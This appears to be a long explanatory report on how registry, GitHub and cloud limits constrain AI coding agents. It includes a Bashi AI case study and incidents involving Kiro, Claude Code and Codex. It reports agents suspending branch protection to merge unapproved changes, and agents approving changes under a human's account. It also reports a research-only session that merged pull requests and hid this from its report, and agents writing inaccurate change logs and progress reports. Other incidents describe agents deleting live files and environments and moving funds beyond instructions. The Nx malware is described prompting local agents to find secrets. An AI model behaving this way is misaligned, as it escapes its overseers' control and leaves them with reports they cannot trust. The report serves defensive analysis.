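npm made staged publishing generally available on 22 May 2026, and from January bypass tokens will only be able to stage a release. A staged version waits in a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, staging itself needs no second factor, so an agent can prepare a release and leave it for Joe to approve.

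Joe can download the waiting files and inspect them before he approves. But npm lets the same person stage and approve a version, so Joe can approve his own agent's work. npm is also introducing batch approval, which lets a user approve up to 100 packages with a single second-factor check. Companies that release many packages together will want this, but someone who approves 100 packages at once probably hasn't inspected most of them.

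Since September 2026 Joe has also been able to create a token that can stage versions but not publish them. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), such a token can still mark versions as deprecated and move *dist-tags*, the labels that point to particular versions. The command `npm install date-tools` normally installs the version labeled `latest`. An agent with a stage-only token could therefore move `latest` back to an old version with a known security hole, which new users would then install.

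PyPI had no equivalent of staging in July 2026. Its plans for "staged previews" depended on a proposed standard for uploads.

### Version numbers and withdrawals

Once npm accepts version 2.4.0 of `date-tools`, nobody can replace it. If Joe withdraws it, he can't restore it, and nobody can reuse the version number.

npm also limits what he may withdraw. In the first 72 hours, he can withdraw a new package only if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. `date-tools` has hundreds of dependents, so npm would refuse.

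The refusal protects those dependents from an agent that tries to tidy up by deleting old releases. It also prevents Joe from withdrawing a bad version that the agent has published. He can instead publish a corrected 2.4.1, point `latest` at it and deprecate 2.4.0, so that anyone who downloads the old version sees a warning. If the agent accidentally packaged a file containing a password, Joe has to change the password, because people may already have copies of the file.

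A little-used package has less protection, because npm would allow the withdrawal. If an agent removed every version, Joe couldn't publish a new version for 24 hours.

PyPI also refuses to accept the same filename twice, even after a deletion, but it has traditionally let owners delete a release that other people use. Owners can instead *yank* a release, which makes installers skip it unless someone requests that exact version. crates.io relies mainly on yanking and, with narrow exceptions, keeps published versions permanently.

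In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A Python release can include several files, such as one for Windows and one for Linux, and owners could previously add more at any time. A thief with a publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old version that careful users had kept because it was stable, though no known attack had done this before the change. The thief could still use the token to publish a new version.

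### Trusted publishing, step by step

The npm rules make a stolen token less useful, and *trusted publishing* removes the need for one. The package's build pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test and package the code, publishes under its own identity. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023, and npm and crates.io followed in July 2025. On npm it works like this:

1. Joe logs in to npm once and names the GitHub organization, the repository and the workflow file (the file that defines the pipeline's jobs) that may publish `date-tools`. He can also name a GitHub environment, which can hold a job until a reviewer approves it.
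2. Someone starts the workflow, for example by pushing a tag named `v2.4.0`. GitHub runs the job on its own machines.
3. The job requests a signed statement of its identity from GitHub, using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). The statement includes the repository, the workflow file and the registry it is meant for.
4. npm verifies GitHub's signature and compares the statement with Joe's configuration.
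5. If they match, npm gives the job a short-lived right to publish that package.
6. The job uploads the package. If the repository and package are public, npm also publishes *provenance*, a signed record of where and how the pipeline built the package.

PyPI uses the same exchange. The token it issues in the fifth step works like an ordinary API token for the project but expires after 15 minutes. *Trusted publishing* (Trail of Bits, 2023) explains that a thief who knows everything in the third step's statement still can't forge it, because only GitHub holds the signing key. Trail of Bits, a security company, did much of the development work for PyPI.

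With trusted publishing, Joe no longer needs to keep a publishing token on his laptop or in the pipeline's stored secrets. If he has removed the old tokens, an agent that searches his files won't find one. npm's *Trusted publishers* warns that tokens keep working alongside trusted publishing until a maintainer disallows them for the package.

Since 3 September 2026, new configurations have let the pipeline stage releases by default, but a maintainer has to opt in to direct publishing. GitHub recommends leaving direct publishing off. Configurations from before 20 May still allow it.

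The fourth step is only as reliable as the name in Joe's configuration. If a GitHub account disappears, someone else may be able to register its name and recreate a repository under it. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported this problem in October. npm ties a configuration to the repository's permanent identity only when the pipeline first publishes successfully, so the vulnerable configurations were those that had never been used. A new configuration now expires if it isn't used to publish within two days. PyPI guards against this by checking the GitHub owner's ID as well as the name.

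### What Shai-Hulud did with stolen tokens

In September 2025 a *worm* (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When a developer or a build server installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of other packages that the token's owner maintained, which then infected their users. GitHub believed that the worm could have kept spreading endlessly if GitHub had not intervened, according to Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025).

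A later variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, used one stolen token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to Akeyless, which sells credential-management software. GitHub then invalidated the existing npm tokens that could publish without a second factor.

Like a coding agent, the worm used the developer's own credentials, so rules that obstruct it also obstruct an agent that publishes by mistake.

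| Date | npm rule | What a token's holder can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | New publishing tokens last at most 90 days | Keep using a new token indefinitely |
| 5 November 2025 | New publishing tokens require a second factor by default | Publish alone, unless the token's creator opted out |
| 9 December 2025 | npm revokes all "classic" tokens | Use an old token with broad access to the account |
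| 22 May 2026 | Maintainers can require approval of staged versions | Release a version without a maintainer, where this is set up |
| 28 July 2026 | npm scans packages before anyone can install them | Deliver malware that the scan recognizes |
| 31 July 2026 | Account changes always require a second factor | Create more tokens or add a maintainer |
| January 2027 (planned) | Bypass tokens can no longer publish directly | Publish alone with a token |

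Limiting token lifetimes would have done little against Mini Shai-Hulud, which needed only 22 minutes. An agent that finds a token during a task doesn't need long either. Short lifetimes mainly help with tokens forgotten in old files. The second factor is a stronger obstacle because a person has to respond to it, but npm won't require it for every direct publish with a token until the January change.

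npm also changed the program that people use to install packages. Attackers often put their code in *install scripts*, which used to run automatically during installation. Since version 12, released in July 2026, the program has run them only with the user's approval, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This is a client-side guardrail. If a blocked script breaks the build, an agent may well approve the script to get the build working.

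### The scan of the contents

Most of npm's checks concern who is publishing. Its main check on the package itself is a scan introduced in July, which usually takes about five minutes. npm then releases the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Since September, maintainers have had to wait for the scan to finish before approving a staged version.

In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the earlier scan but doubts that it will catch enough, since GitHub's existing technology left hundreds of malicious packages on npm each day. Scanning sooner doesn't help with malware the scanner can't recognize. GitHub says it blocks the malware it can detect and is working to improve detection.

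The scan is even less useful against an agent's mistakes, because a function that returns the wrong date or deletes the wrong folder can look like any other function. Legitimate security tools can look like malware, so npm has begun requiring their maintainers to declare what the package does and to publish it by a method that enforces a second authentication factor.

### Versions less than a day old

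A bad release does most of its harm before anyone notices it, so how quickly people install new versions matters. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found in November that 60% of organizations run *dependencies* (packages their software relies on) at versions released less than 24 hours earlier, and that these versions appeared in 21% of cloud applications. Datadog sells monitoring software and took the figures from services its customers were running, so these versions had already been deployed beyond developers' laptops.

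The figure is less surprising given that the median organization has 362 dependencies across its cloud applications. If each had a new release every two months, about six would come out every day, and an organization that always installs the newest version would nearly always be running a release less than a day old.

A particular bad release wouldn't necessarily reach 60% of organizations, because only those that depend on the package would install it. They may not know that they depend on it, since 86% of dependencies in npm are indirect, meaning that another package brought them in. If Joe's agent publishes a broken `date-tools` in the evening, companies that have never heard of the package could be running it in production by the next morning.

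Datadog says the community usually identifies and contains hijacked packages within a few hours, so it recommends a *cooldown*, a waiting period before adopting a new version. A company that waits a day would avoid installing most hijacked releases, though Datadog's figures don't show how many organizations install new versions in the first few hours.

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. The npm program has had an optional minimum age for new versions since February 2026, according to Socket's *npm Introduces minimumReleaseAge and Bulk OIDC Configuration* (2026). Both delays depend on settings at the company that installs the package. The registry still delivers the new version to anyone who requests it.

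### Publishing from an unreviewed branch

Trusted publishing removes the token from Joe's laptop, but his GitHub credential can still lead to a release. An agent that can push to an unprotected branch can edit the release workflow there and make it run immediately. GitHub's signed statement still identifies the right repository and workflow file, and npm's configuration has no field for a branch, so npm accepts the release although nobody has reviewed the code.

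Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes how attackers pushed a rogue workflow to a throwaway branch under the trusted workflow's filename. The remedy is to create a GitHub environment that only jobs on main may use and name it in npm's configuration. A job on any other branch can't obtain a statement that includes the environment, so npm refuses its release.

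Tags can cause a similar problem without any edit to the workflow. The example workflow in npm's documentation publishes whenever someone pushes a version tag, and a tag can point to an unmerged commit. An agent asked to "release the fix" might tag its own branch and start the pipeline. npm suggests rules that limit who can create release tags.

PyPI's *Security model* recommends treating a trusted publisher like an API token, so anyone who shouldn't have the token shouldn't be able to run the workflow. By that standard, write access to a repository amounts to a publishing credential if no rules restrict who can run the workflow.

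### When the change has already been merged

Suppose Joe's team has set all of this up. `date-tools` disallows tokens, only the release workflow on main can publish, and the team has opted in to direct publishing so that each merge produces a release. Joe asks his agent to make the package faster. The agent's version is faster but calculates the wrong date after 29 February. The tests don't cover leap years, and Ana approves the change without noticing the bug.

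The workflow then runs on main. GitHub's statement is accurate and matches npm's configuration. The version number is unused, and the scan finds no malware. npm publishes the package with provenance that correctly identifies the team's own repository and pipeline as its source. Every registry check passes because the team's own process produced the release.

PyPI or crates.io would also accept the equivalent Python or Rust package. Provenance would help the team trace the fault to a commit afterwards, but it is not evidence that the code is correct.

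On npm, the team could allow the workflow only to stage versions, so someone would have to approve each release and might run more tests first. That would also catch a release that nobody intended to make. But the approver could easily miss the leap-year fault, as Ana did, especially since the staged package contains the built files and not a list of changes.

A cooldown wouldn't help much either. Researchers often find malware within three days because they are looking for it, but a leap-year fault published in December 2026 might go unnoticed until 2028.

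## Which limits can the developer's own credential switch off or satisfy?

Joe's faulty release reached npm because it met every rule. An agent can also get past a rule by turning it off, if its credential has permission to do so. In many companies, that permission belongs to the administrator whose login is on the laptop.

### Who can lift each limit

In the table, "lift" means to turn a limit off, remove it or make an exception to it. The third column shows who can usually lift each limit before a company changes anyone's permissions.

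| Limit | Permission that lifts it | Who holds it by default | Where it can be moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub branch protection or repository ruleset | Edit the repository's rules | Repository administrators | Organization owners, through an organization ruleset |
| GitHub organization ruleset | Manage the organization's rulesets | Organization owners | Enterprise administrators, through an enterprise ruleset |
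| GitHub required review | None needed: an approval from a second account satisfies it | Everyone with write access | Named code owners |
| RDS deletion protection | Modify the database | Anyone who manages databases | A reserved role, through an SCP |
| DynamoDB deletion protection | Update the table | Anyone who manages tables | A reserved role, through an SCP |
| CloudFormation termination protection | Change termination protection | Account administrators | A reserved role, through an SCP |
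| Cloud SQL deletion protection | Update the database instance | Project owners and database administrators | A named group, through a deny policy |
| Google project lien | Remove liens | Project owners | A process that needs several approvers |
| Azure delete lock | Delete locks | Owners and user access administrators | Administrators of the whole subscription, if the lock is set there |
| PostgreSQL table rights | Own the table or administer the database | The role that created the table | The deployment system |
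| Old file versions in S3 | Delete a file version | Account administrators | A reserved role, through an SCP |
| Retention lock, governance mode | Bypass governance retention | Account administrators | A reserved role, through an SCP |
| Retention lock, compliance mode | None until the lock expires | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Railway's 48-hour deletion window | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Service control policy | Edit or detach the policy | Management account administrators | A separate security account, by delegation |
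| npm's ban on tokens for a package | Change the package's settings, with a second factor | Package maintainers | Fewer maintainers |
| npm's ban on reusing a version number | None | Nobody | Not applicable |

### One administrator, four limits

Suppose Joe administers his company's production AWS account and the GitHub repository for the application that runs there, and his agent can use both logins.

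AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) states that no user can delete a database while it is protected, but that customers can turn the protection off with a few clicks. The permission to turn it off is also the one Joe uses to add storage, so his agent has it too. CloudFormation's termination protection has its own permission, which a company can reserve for one role without interfering with routine updates.

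On GitHub, Joe controls the branch rules because he administers the repository. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, a colleague with write access can push, approve and merge but can't change the rules. Someone with the next role up, Maintain, can't change them either. A team can apply a branch rule to administrators too, but Joe can reverse that setting.

GitHub has split the administrator's powers so that fewer people need all of them. Companies on its enterprise cloud plan can create custom roles, and since August 2022 one permission has let a role bypass branch protection (GitHub, 2022). A second permission, added in February 2023, lets a role create, edit and delete the rules without the administrator's other rights (GitHub, 2023). A token can also have fewer permissions than its owner. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for protected branches* states that a fine-grained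 token can change branch protection only if it includes write access to the repository's "Administration" permission. Joe could give his agent a token without that access, but the token would still act as Joe, so the team should also extend the rule to administrators.

The company could instead move the rule to the organization level. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* states that only organization owners, and anyone they have given a specific permission, can change rules there. Joe could read the ruleset from his repository but not edit it there. In a small company this may change nothing, because the person who administers the repository often owns the organization too.

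Nobody, including Joe, can shorten a retention lock in compliance mode. Only the management account can remove a service control policy, so Joe's agent can't do it unless he also keeps that account's login on his laptop.

So a limit's strictness matters less than which account can lift it. A modest rule that only another account can lift can stop an agent that would get past a strict rule Joe's account can lift.

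### How Bashi AI's agents worked

The most detailed evidence on agents that hold these permissions comes from Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software for credit funds. Adam Manji, its technical lead, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside review of how a company protects customer data, and had to explain how each change reached the product. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines all 786 pull requests that the team merged in its product repository from 21 July to 16 October 2026.

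The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One kept track of the work and ran the merges, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and passed on approvals, and others each worked on a feature or a data task. All these sessions used his GitHub login, which could open pull requests, approve them, merge them and administer branch protection. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

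The team's rule covered two branches, main and production. A change needed one approval from an account other than the author's and had to pass a required set of tests. GitHub also withdrew an approval when new commits arrived.

Manji compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of the agent sessions. For each merge, Manji's program checked whether another account had already approved the exact final commit and whether the required tests had already passed on it. GitHub enforces these conditions itself when protection is on, so the program mainly served to find merges that protection hadn't covered. Manji also matched approval and merge commands in the transcripts to events on GitHub, and a hand check of 30 matches found one error.

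Manji attributed 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) to work involving agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent, such as a line in a commit naming it as co-author. The other 428 were attributed to agents because they came from the lead's account, and transcripts confirmed this for 330 of the 342 that could be checked.

### Protection switched off around a merge

At first the rule didn't bind administrators, and most merges skipped the approval. Through 27 September, the tests had passed before 379 of 391 merges, but only 103 merges had both passing tests and the approval. These counts exclude updates from a bot that maintains dependencies.

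On 25 September, an agent session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed the extension. That session and its helpers then merged nine pull requests as administrators and restored the extension a little over two hours after removing it. Nobody had approved any of the ten pull requests merged that day.

The team began working under the one-approval rule on 28 September, but the agents kept suspending it. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the settings before or after would have seen the rule in place.

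From 30 September the team was fixing a security problem and had recorded an emergency change. Scripts now stopped the rule from applying to administrators before each merge and reapplied it immediately afterwards. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into main or production broke the team's own rule, all but one under the emergency change. A colleague approved 13 of the 17 after the fact, and nobody approved the other four.

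Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. The transcripts don't include changes made on GitHub's website, so a person may have made others there. The same login let a session both approve a change and suspend the rule that required the approval.

Suspending the rule also left the team's merge script as the only check on the test results. On 1 October, after a failed job was re-run, the script read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required tests. It merged four pull requests and recorded them as passing, although three had failed and the tests on the fourth hadn't started. GitHub would have refused all four merges if protection had been on. The failure came from a test that depended on the date and was also failing on main, so the harm was probably small.

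### Seventy-one approvals

From 3 October the team left enforcement on, and all 263 merges into main up to 16 October had the required approval and passing tests on the final commit. This is good evidence that branch protection works when nobody suspends it. While the team worked under the rule, GitHub withdrew 106 approvals because a later commit had changed the pull request, and all but one of the affected pull requests got a new approval before merging.

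However, for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those, the engineer's change also showed signs of having been written by an agent. In such a case, an agent wrote the code under one person's name and another agent approved it under a second person's name, but GitHub recorded the author and approver as two people.

The arrangement was deliberate. The reviewing session read an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed, and submitted the approval as Manji. Sometimes Manji had made the decision himself, and sometimes he had left it to the session. He kept no record of which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 approved changes a person had considered. By the end of the study, 43 of those changes had reached production.

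An engineer's account approved the other 192 merges, and Manji's sessions had opened 185 of those pull requests. Agents were also involved in these approvals. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. When asked whether they read and understood every changed line, the engineers rated themselves three and four out of five.

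GitHub also counts conditional approvals. On 16 October the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. Both were merged through Manji's account without the fix. A reviewer who wants a condition to hold has to request changes, because the text of an approval doesn't affect whether GitHub allows a merge.

### A stack merged in 58 seconds

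Agents at Bashi AI often split a large change into a *stack*, a chain of pull requests, each built on the branch of the one before. Only the first pull request targets main. The rest target working branches, which the team's rule didn't cover.

On 14 October, one engineer approved a stack of eight pull requests that redesigned the product's interface, within about ten minutes and with a written review of each. The session in charge of merging then used Manji's account to merge the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds.

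Each merge added a commit to the pull request below it, so six of the seven pull requests merged with approvals for an earlier version of their contents. Tests on those six started about eight to eleven minutes after the merges and all passed, but GitHub had not required them before merging into a working branch.

The last step was different because it was a merge into main. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, had altered the lowest pull request, so GitHub withdrew the approval on that pull request. The engineer approved it again, the tests ran, and the change merged.

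This didn't break the team's rule, and checking only the combined result is a reasonable way to handle a stack, but it means a single approval covers eight changes. About 35 minutes passed between the combination and the final approval, and GitHub's records don't show how much of that time the engineer spent reading.

### Forty-five written corrections

Manji tried to correct the agents in writing. On 19 August, a session that was only supposed to research a question and report back merged two pull requests anyway and replaced a third with its own. The session left this out of its report, and the team found out from a routine query.

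Between 21 September and 8 October, Manji's team added 45 standing corrections to files that later sessions read. Mechanisms enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only instructions, so they depended on a session receiving the file and following it. Branch protection would now block an unapproved merge into main, but a session told not to merge could still merge an approved pull request.

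### What to make of one startup's numbers

The study covers one repository and three people, with two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. He also manages the two engineers who answered his questions. A model helped classify the 45 corrections, and no second person checked the classification.

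Manji also had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and the others went back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days. GitHub's audit log wasn't available through its API on the company's plan. For the earlier history of the protection settings, Manji relied on transcripts and on a change log that agents had helped write, which listed the four failed merges as passing.

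The 27% is therefore not an estimate for other companies. The share would be zero on a team that never lets agents submit approvals, and could be much higher on one that delegates more. The finding about permissions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the sample. GitHub accepted these approvals and settings changes because the account had the right to make them, as any administrator's account would. Manji also had little to gain from publishing results that an auditor might hold against his company.

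Manji suggests giving agents their own identities, letting only people change protection settings, and requiring approval from a human code owner. Separate identities alone wouldn't be enough, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. With a code-owner rule, agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't count. A person also needs to own the file that names the code owners, since GitHub lets anyone with write access define them.

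The team hadn't yet tried any of this. Three days after the study ended, its agents were still using the lead's account.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

At Bashi AI, agents suspended a rule that applied to them. In an outage at Amazon in December 2025, the usual approval step appears not to have applied.

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated the tool as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need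 it.

Adversa AI says the cause was that Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions, which were wider than usual, so the two-person check was never triggered. It adds that engineers rebuilt the environment from backups and from the code that described it.

In a rebuttal published the day after the report, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". By default, Kiro asks for authorization before acting, but this guardrail is client-side, and the engineer running the tool answers the prompt.

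The two accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. Both describe a role with more permissions than it should have had, and Amazon hasn't disputed that nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that supports limiting the role itself, which would have stopped both the person and the agent. Neither account explains which system enforced the approval step, so it isn't clear whether the role was explicitly exempt or acted through a route without the check.

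The Financial Times also reported that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. This fits well enough with an explanation of user error, since an engineer's role was set up wrongly and there was no second check to catch it, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile.

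Amazon hasn't given enough detail to show how much the new rule limits an agent. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer. If peers review only access, an engineer may also get into production for an hour without anyone checking what the agent does there, whereas a review of each change would cover the deletion itself. The rule doesn't seem to apply only to AI. After separate outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, according to Fortune (2026).

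### The case for exceptions

There are good reasons to let someone lift most limits. If a bad change is taking customers offline at 3 a.m. and the only colleague who could approve the fix is asleep, a required review makes the outage longer. A team that has been locked out once is also likely to give everyone permanent administrator rights. The SOC 2 standard on changes provides for emergencies, and Manji expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval at all.

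Bashi AI's team had a recorded reason to move fast during its emergency, but the exception applied to the account the agents used every day, and a script used it for merge after merge. Lifting the rule for administrators removed the test requirement along with the approval requirement. The team had no stated reason to skip the tests, and without them the merge script's error went through. With separate rulesets, a team could let an emergency account skip the review and still require the tests.

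A better arrangement is *emergency access*, a separate identity that can lift certain limits for a short time, with a log of everything it does. On AWS, Joe would switch to a role like `emergency-delete` in the earlier example policy.

This protects against an agent only if the agent can't make the same switch. If Joe's everyday login can assume the emergency role without another step, so can his agent. AWS can require a second factor before it grants a role, so a person has to take part, as with npm's security-key check. Even then, if Joe opens the emergency session in the terminal where his agent is working, the agent inherits it. He would need to use a browser or machine that the agent can't reach, which is inconvenient during a night-time emergency and easy to skip.

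The time limit gives only limited protection, because an agent can do damage within seconds. AWS can issue a role's temporary credentials for as little as 15 minutes, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Bashi AI's agents took ten seconds to relax a rule, merge and restore the rule. Expiry mainly helps when someone opens a session for a real emergency and forgets to close it. It is still more reliable than a script that restores the rule afterwards, because the script may crash before it finishes.

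The service should write the log, and the emergency identity should not be able to change or delete it. An agent's account of what it did, or a change log that agents help to write, can repeat the agent's mistakes. For rulesets only, GitHub keeps a 180-day history of changes, from which an administrator can restore an earlier version, and has a separate page that shows when someone bypassed a rule. Bashi AI used branch protection, where the settings show only the current rule, so Manji had to find the ten-second change in the transcripts. Alerting a colleague whenever the emergency identity is in use makes it more likely that somebody will check the records.

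A log still shows only which account acted. An approval shows that a person decided only if it comes through something the agent can't operate, such as a colleague's security key. GitHub offers a version of this for its push rules. A contributor asks to bypass the rule, a designated group receives an email and decides, and an unanswered request expires after seven days. This works for an agent's requests too, unless agents also control the approvers' accounts.

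Companies can also keep emergency access narrow, because most emergencies only require repairs. Joe may urgently need to add storage, undo a bad change or restore a backup, but he will rarely need to delete a production database that quickly. One role could allow the repairs with only his second factor, while deletion could also require a colleague's approval. A compliance-mode lock has no emergency exception, which is reasonable for a backup, but a company with a legal duty to erase personal data has to consider that duty when choosing the lock period.

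A team of three can't always find a second person to approve access at night. It could let the on-call engineer open the repair role alone with a security key and have a colleague review the log the next day. This is weaker than advance approval because the review can't prevent a wrong deletion, but it keeps the permission out of the login that the agents use for everything else.

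## Which harms do server-side limits leave untouched?

An agent can do some harm without running into a server-side limit, either because no request reaches a service or because the request looks like ordinary work. In these cases, it makes no difference who can lift the limit.

| Harm | What the service receives | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets or source code | An ordinary upload, or nothing | Fewer and shorter-lived credentials on the laptop |
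| Lost local files | Nothing | A sandbox, and a copy on a server |
| A permitted but wrong write | A valid request from someone entitled to make it | A separate account with little in it; rules inside the database |
| Runaway spending | Many valid, billable requests | A hard spending cap |
| Harmful code that passes review | A change that meets every rule | Limits on what merged code can reach |
| An act on an outside service | A valid request under another company's rules | Keeping that service's credential away from the agent |

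### Secrets that leave the laptop

Nx is a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published infected versions of it on npm, which stayed up for four hours. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, a script in the package searched each computer that installed it for sensitive data. The script also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini. The security company Snyk says the malware prompted these agents to look for sensitive files. The malware then uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories.

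TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 such repositories. The malware looked for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and AI tool settings.

This was an attack, not an agent's mistake, but it relied on the agent's ability to read whatever the developer can read. Opening a file on a laptop involves no server. The upload did involve one, but the malware posted the data under the victims' own accounts, according to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. GitHub received what looked like a routine request from a logged-in developer to create a repository.

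Server-side limits don't stop an agent from leaking source code that a developer has already downloaded. GitHub checks the developer's permission at download, but after that the developer's laptop holds a complete copy, and an agent can send it anywhere.

An agent can also leak secrets without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the data-security company Cyera, cites a bug report in which Claude Code read API keys from a developer's files and exposed them while it worked. If the model runs on its maker's servers, any secret the agent reads is also sent there.

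A service can scan uploads for text that looks like a key, but TAG Security reports that the Nx malware encoded its files twice, which would hide a key from a simple scan. Leaving less to steal is more reliable, and Strumpflohner advises developers not to keep tokens as plain text in settings files. Short token lifetimes also help. According to Datadog Security Labs, three weeks after the Nx theft, the Shai-Hulud attackers got into more npm projects using stolen tokens that their owners hadn't replaced. An npm token with today's default lifetime of seven days would have expired by then.

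### Files that exist only on the laptop

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. According to Internetua's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the developer was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data and had asked Claude to copy the files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

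Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test folder, which contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that only point to another location, in this case the live files. When Claude cleared out the test folder, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, when it should have removed about 7,300.

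Claude told the developer straight away that it had broken something, but the project's Git history was gone too. Git keeps that history in a hidden folder, usually next to the files, so a commit protects against a bad edit but not against losing the folder. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

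The exact numbers come from one Reddit post that is no longer online, but there are similar reports about more than one company's agent. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and losing 700 GB from the whole drive. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss during a test of protections meant to prevent it.

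No server could refuse these deletions because none received a request. If the developer had pushed the project to GitHub, the copy there would have survived, and a rule against force pushes and branch deletions would have protected it from the agent's later commands. But a push covers only files that Git tracks, and developers often leave out large data files and local settings. A file-syncing service would have deleted its copies too, though many such services keep deleted files for a few weeks.

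The most direct control is a sandbox on the developer's machine. If Claude could have written only to the test folder, the live files would have been safe, as long as the sandbox checked each file's real location and not just its path through the junction.

### Transfers and records that nobody asked for

Claude Code issue 46947 is a bug report from a user who traded on Bitget, a cryptocurrency exchange. As Halamish and Tokarev summarize it, the user asked Claude Code to close one trading position. Claude wrote and ran code that also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, from the user's spot wallet to the futures wallet. This was nearly all the USDT available.

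The money still belonged to the user, and the summary mentions no loss. But a futures wallet holds collateral for bets on price movements, and a losing bet can use it up.

skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, lists one for Bitget with commands to place orders, transfer funds between accounts and withdraw money. Bitget had no reason to refuse the transfer, because customers routinely move money between their own wallets and Bitget never saw the conversation in which Claude was told to close only one position.

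The closest control is a separate account that holds only the money the agent may risk. Bitget's own trading agent, GetClaw, trades in an isolated sub-account, according to TradeInformer's *Bitget gives GetClaw its own trading account*. If an exchange lets customers create keys that can trade but not transfer, such a key would also have blocked this transfer. Neither measure prevents bad trades. Halamish and Tokarev also list a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days.

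Server-side limits also let false records through. Suppose Joe asks his agent to fill in missing delivery dates, and it invents plausible ones. The database accepts them because the SQL is valid, Joe's role has permission to update the table, and every value is a date. At Bashi AI, the change log that agents helped write listed four merges as passing when the required tests had not passed.

Halamish and Tokarev have a category for silent failures like these. Their main example is an agent that invented progress reports to hide failed steps from its operator. They take the example from another report and don't name the operator or the system, so it is weaker evidence than the Bashi AI records.

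A database *constraint*, a rule that the server applies to every write, can reject a delivery date earlier than the order date or a refund larger than the payment. It can't reject a date that is possible but wrong. If roles can add rows to a table but not change or delete them, the original value is at least preserved. Point-in-time recovery can also restore it, but people may rely on the wrong date until after the backups have expired.

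### The $47,000 loop

Halamish and Tokarev list three incidents in which agents stuck in a loop ran up bills of $47,000. They describe one as a research pipeline built with LangChain, a toolkit for applications that use language models, and another as a multi-agent system. The third was a data-processing job that made 2.3 million API calls in a weekend.

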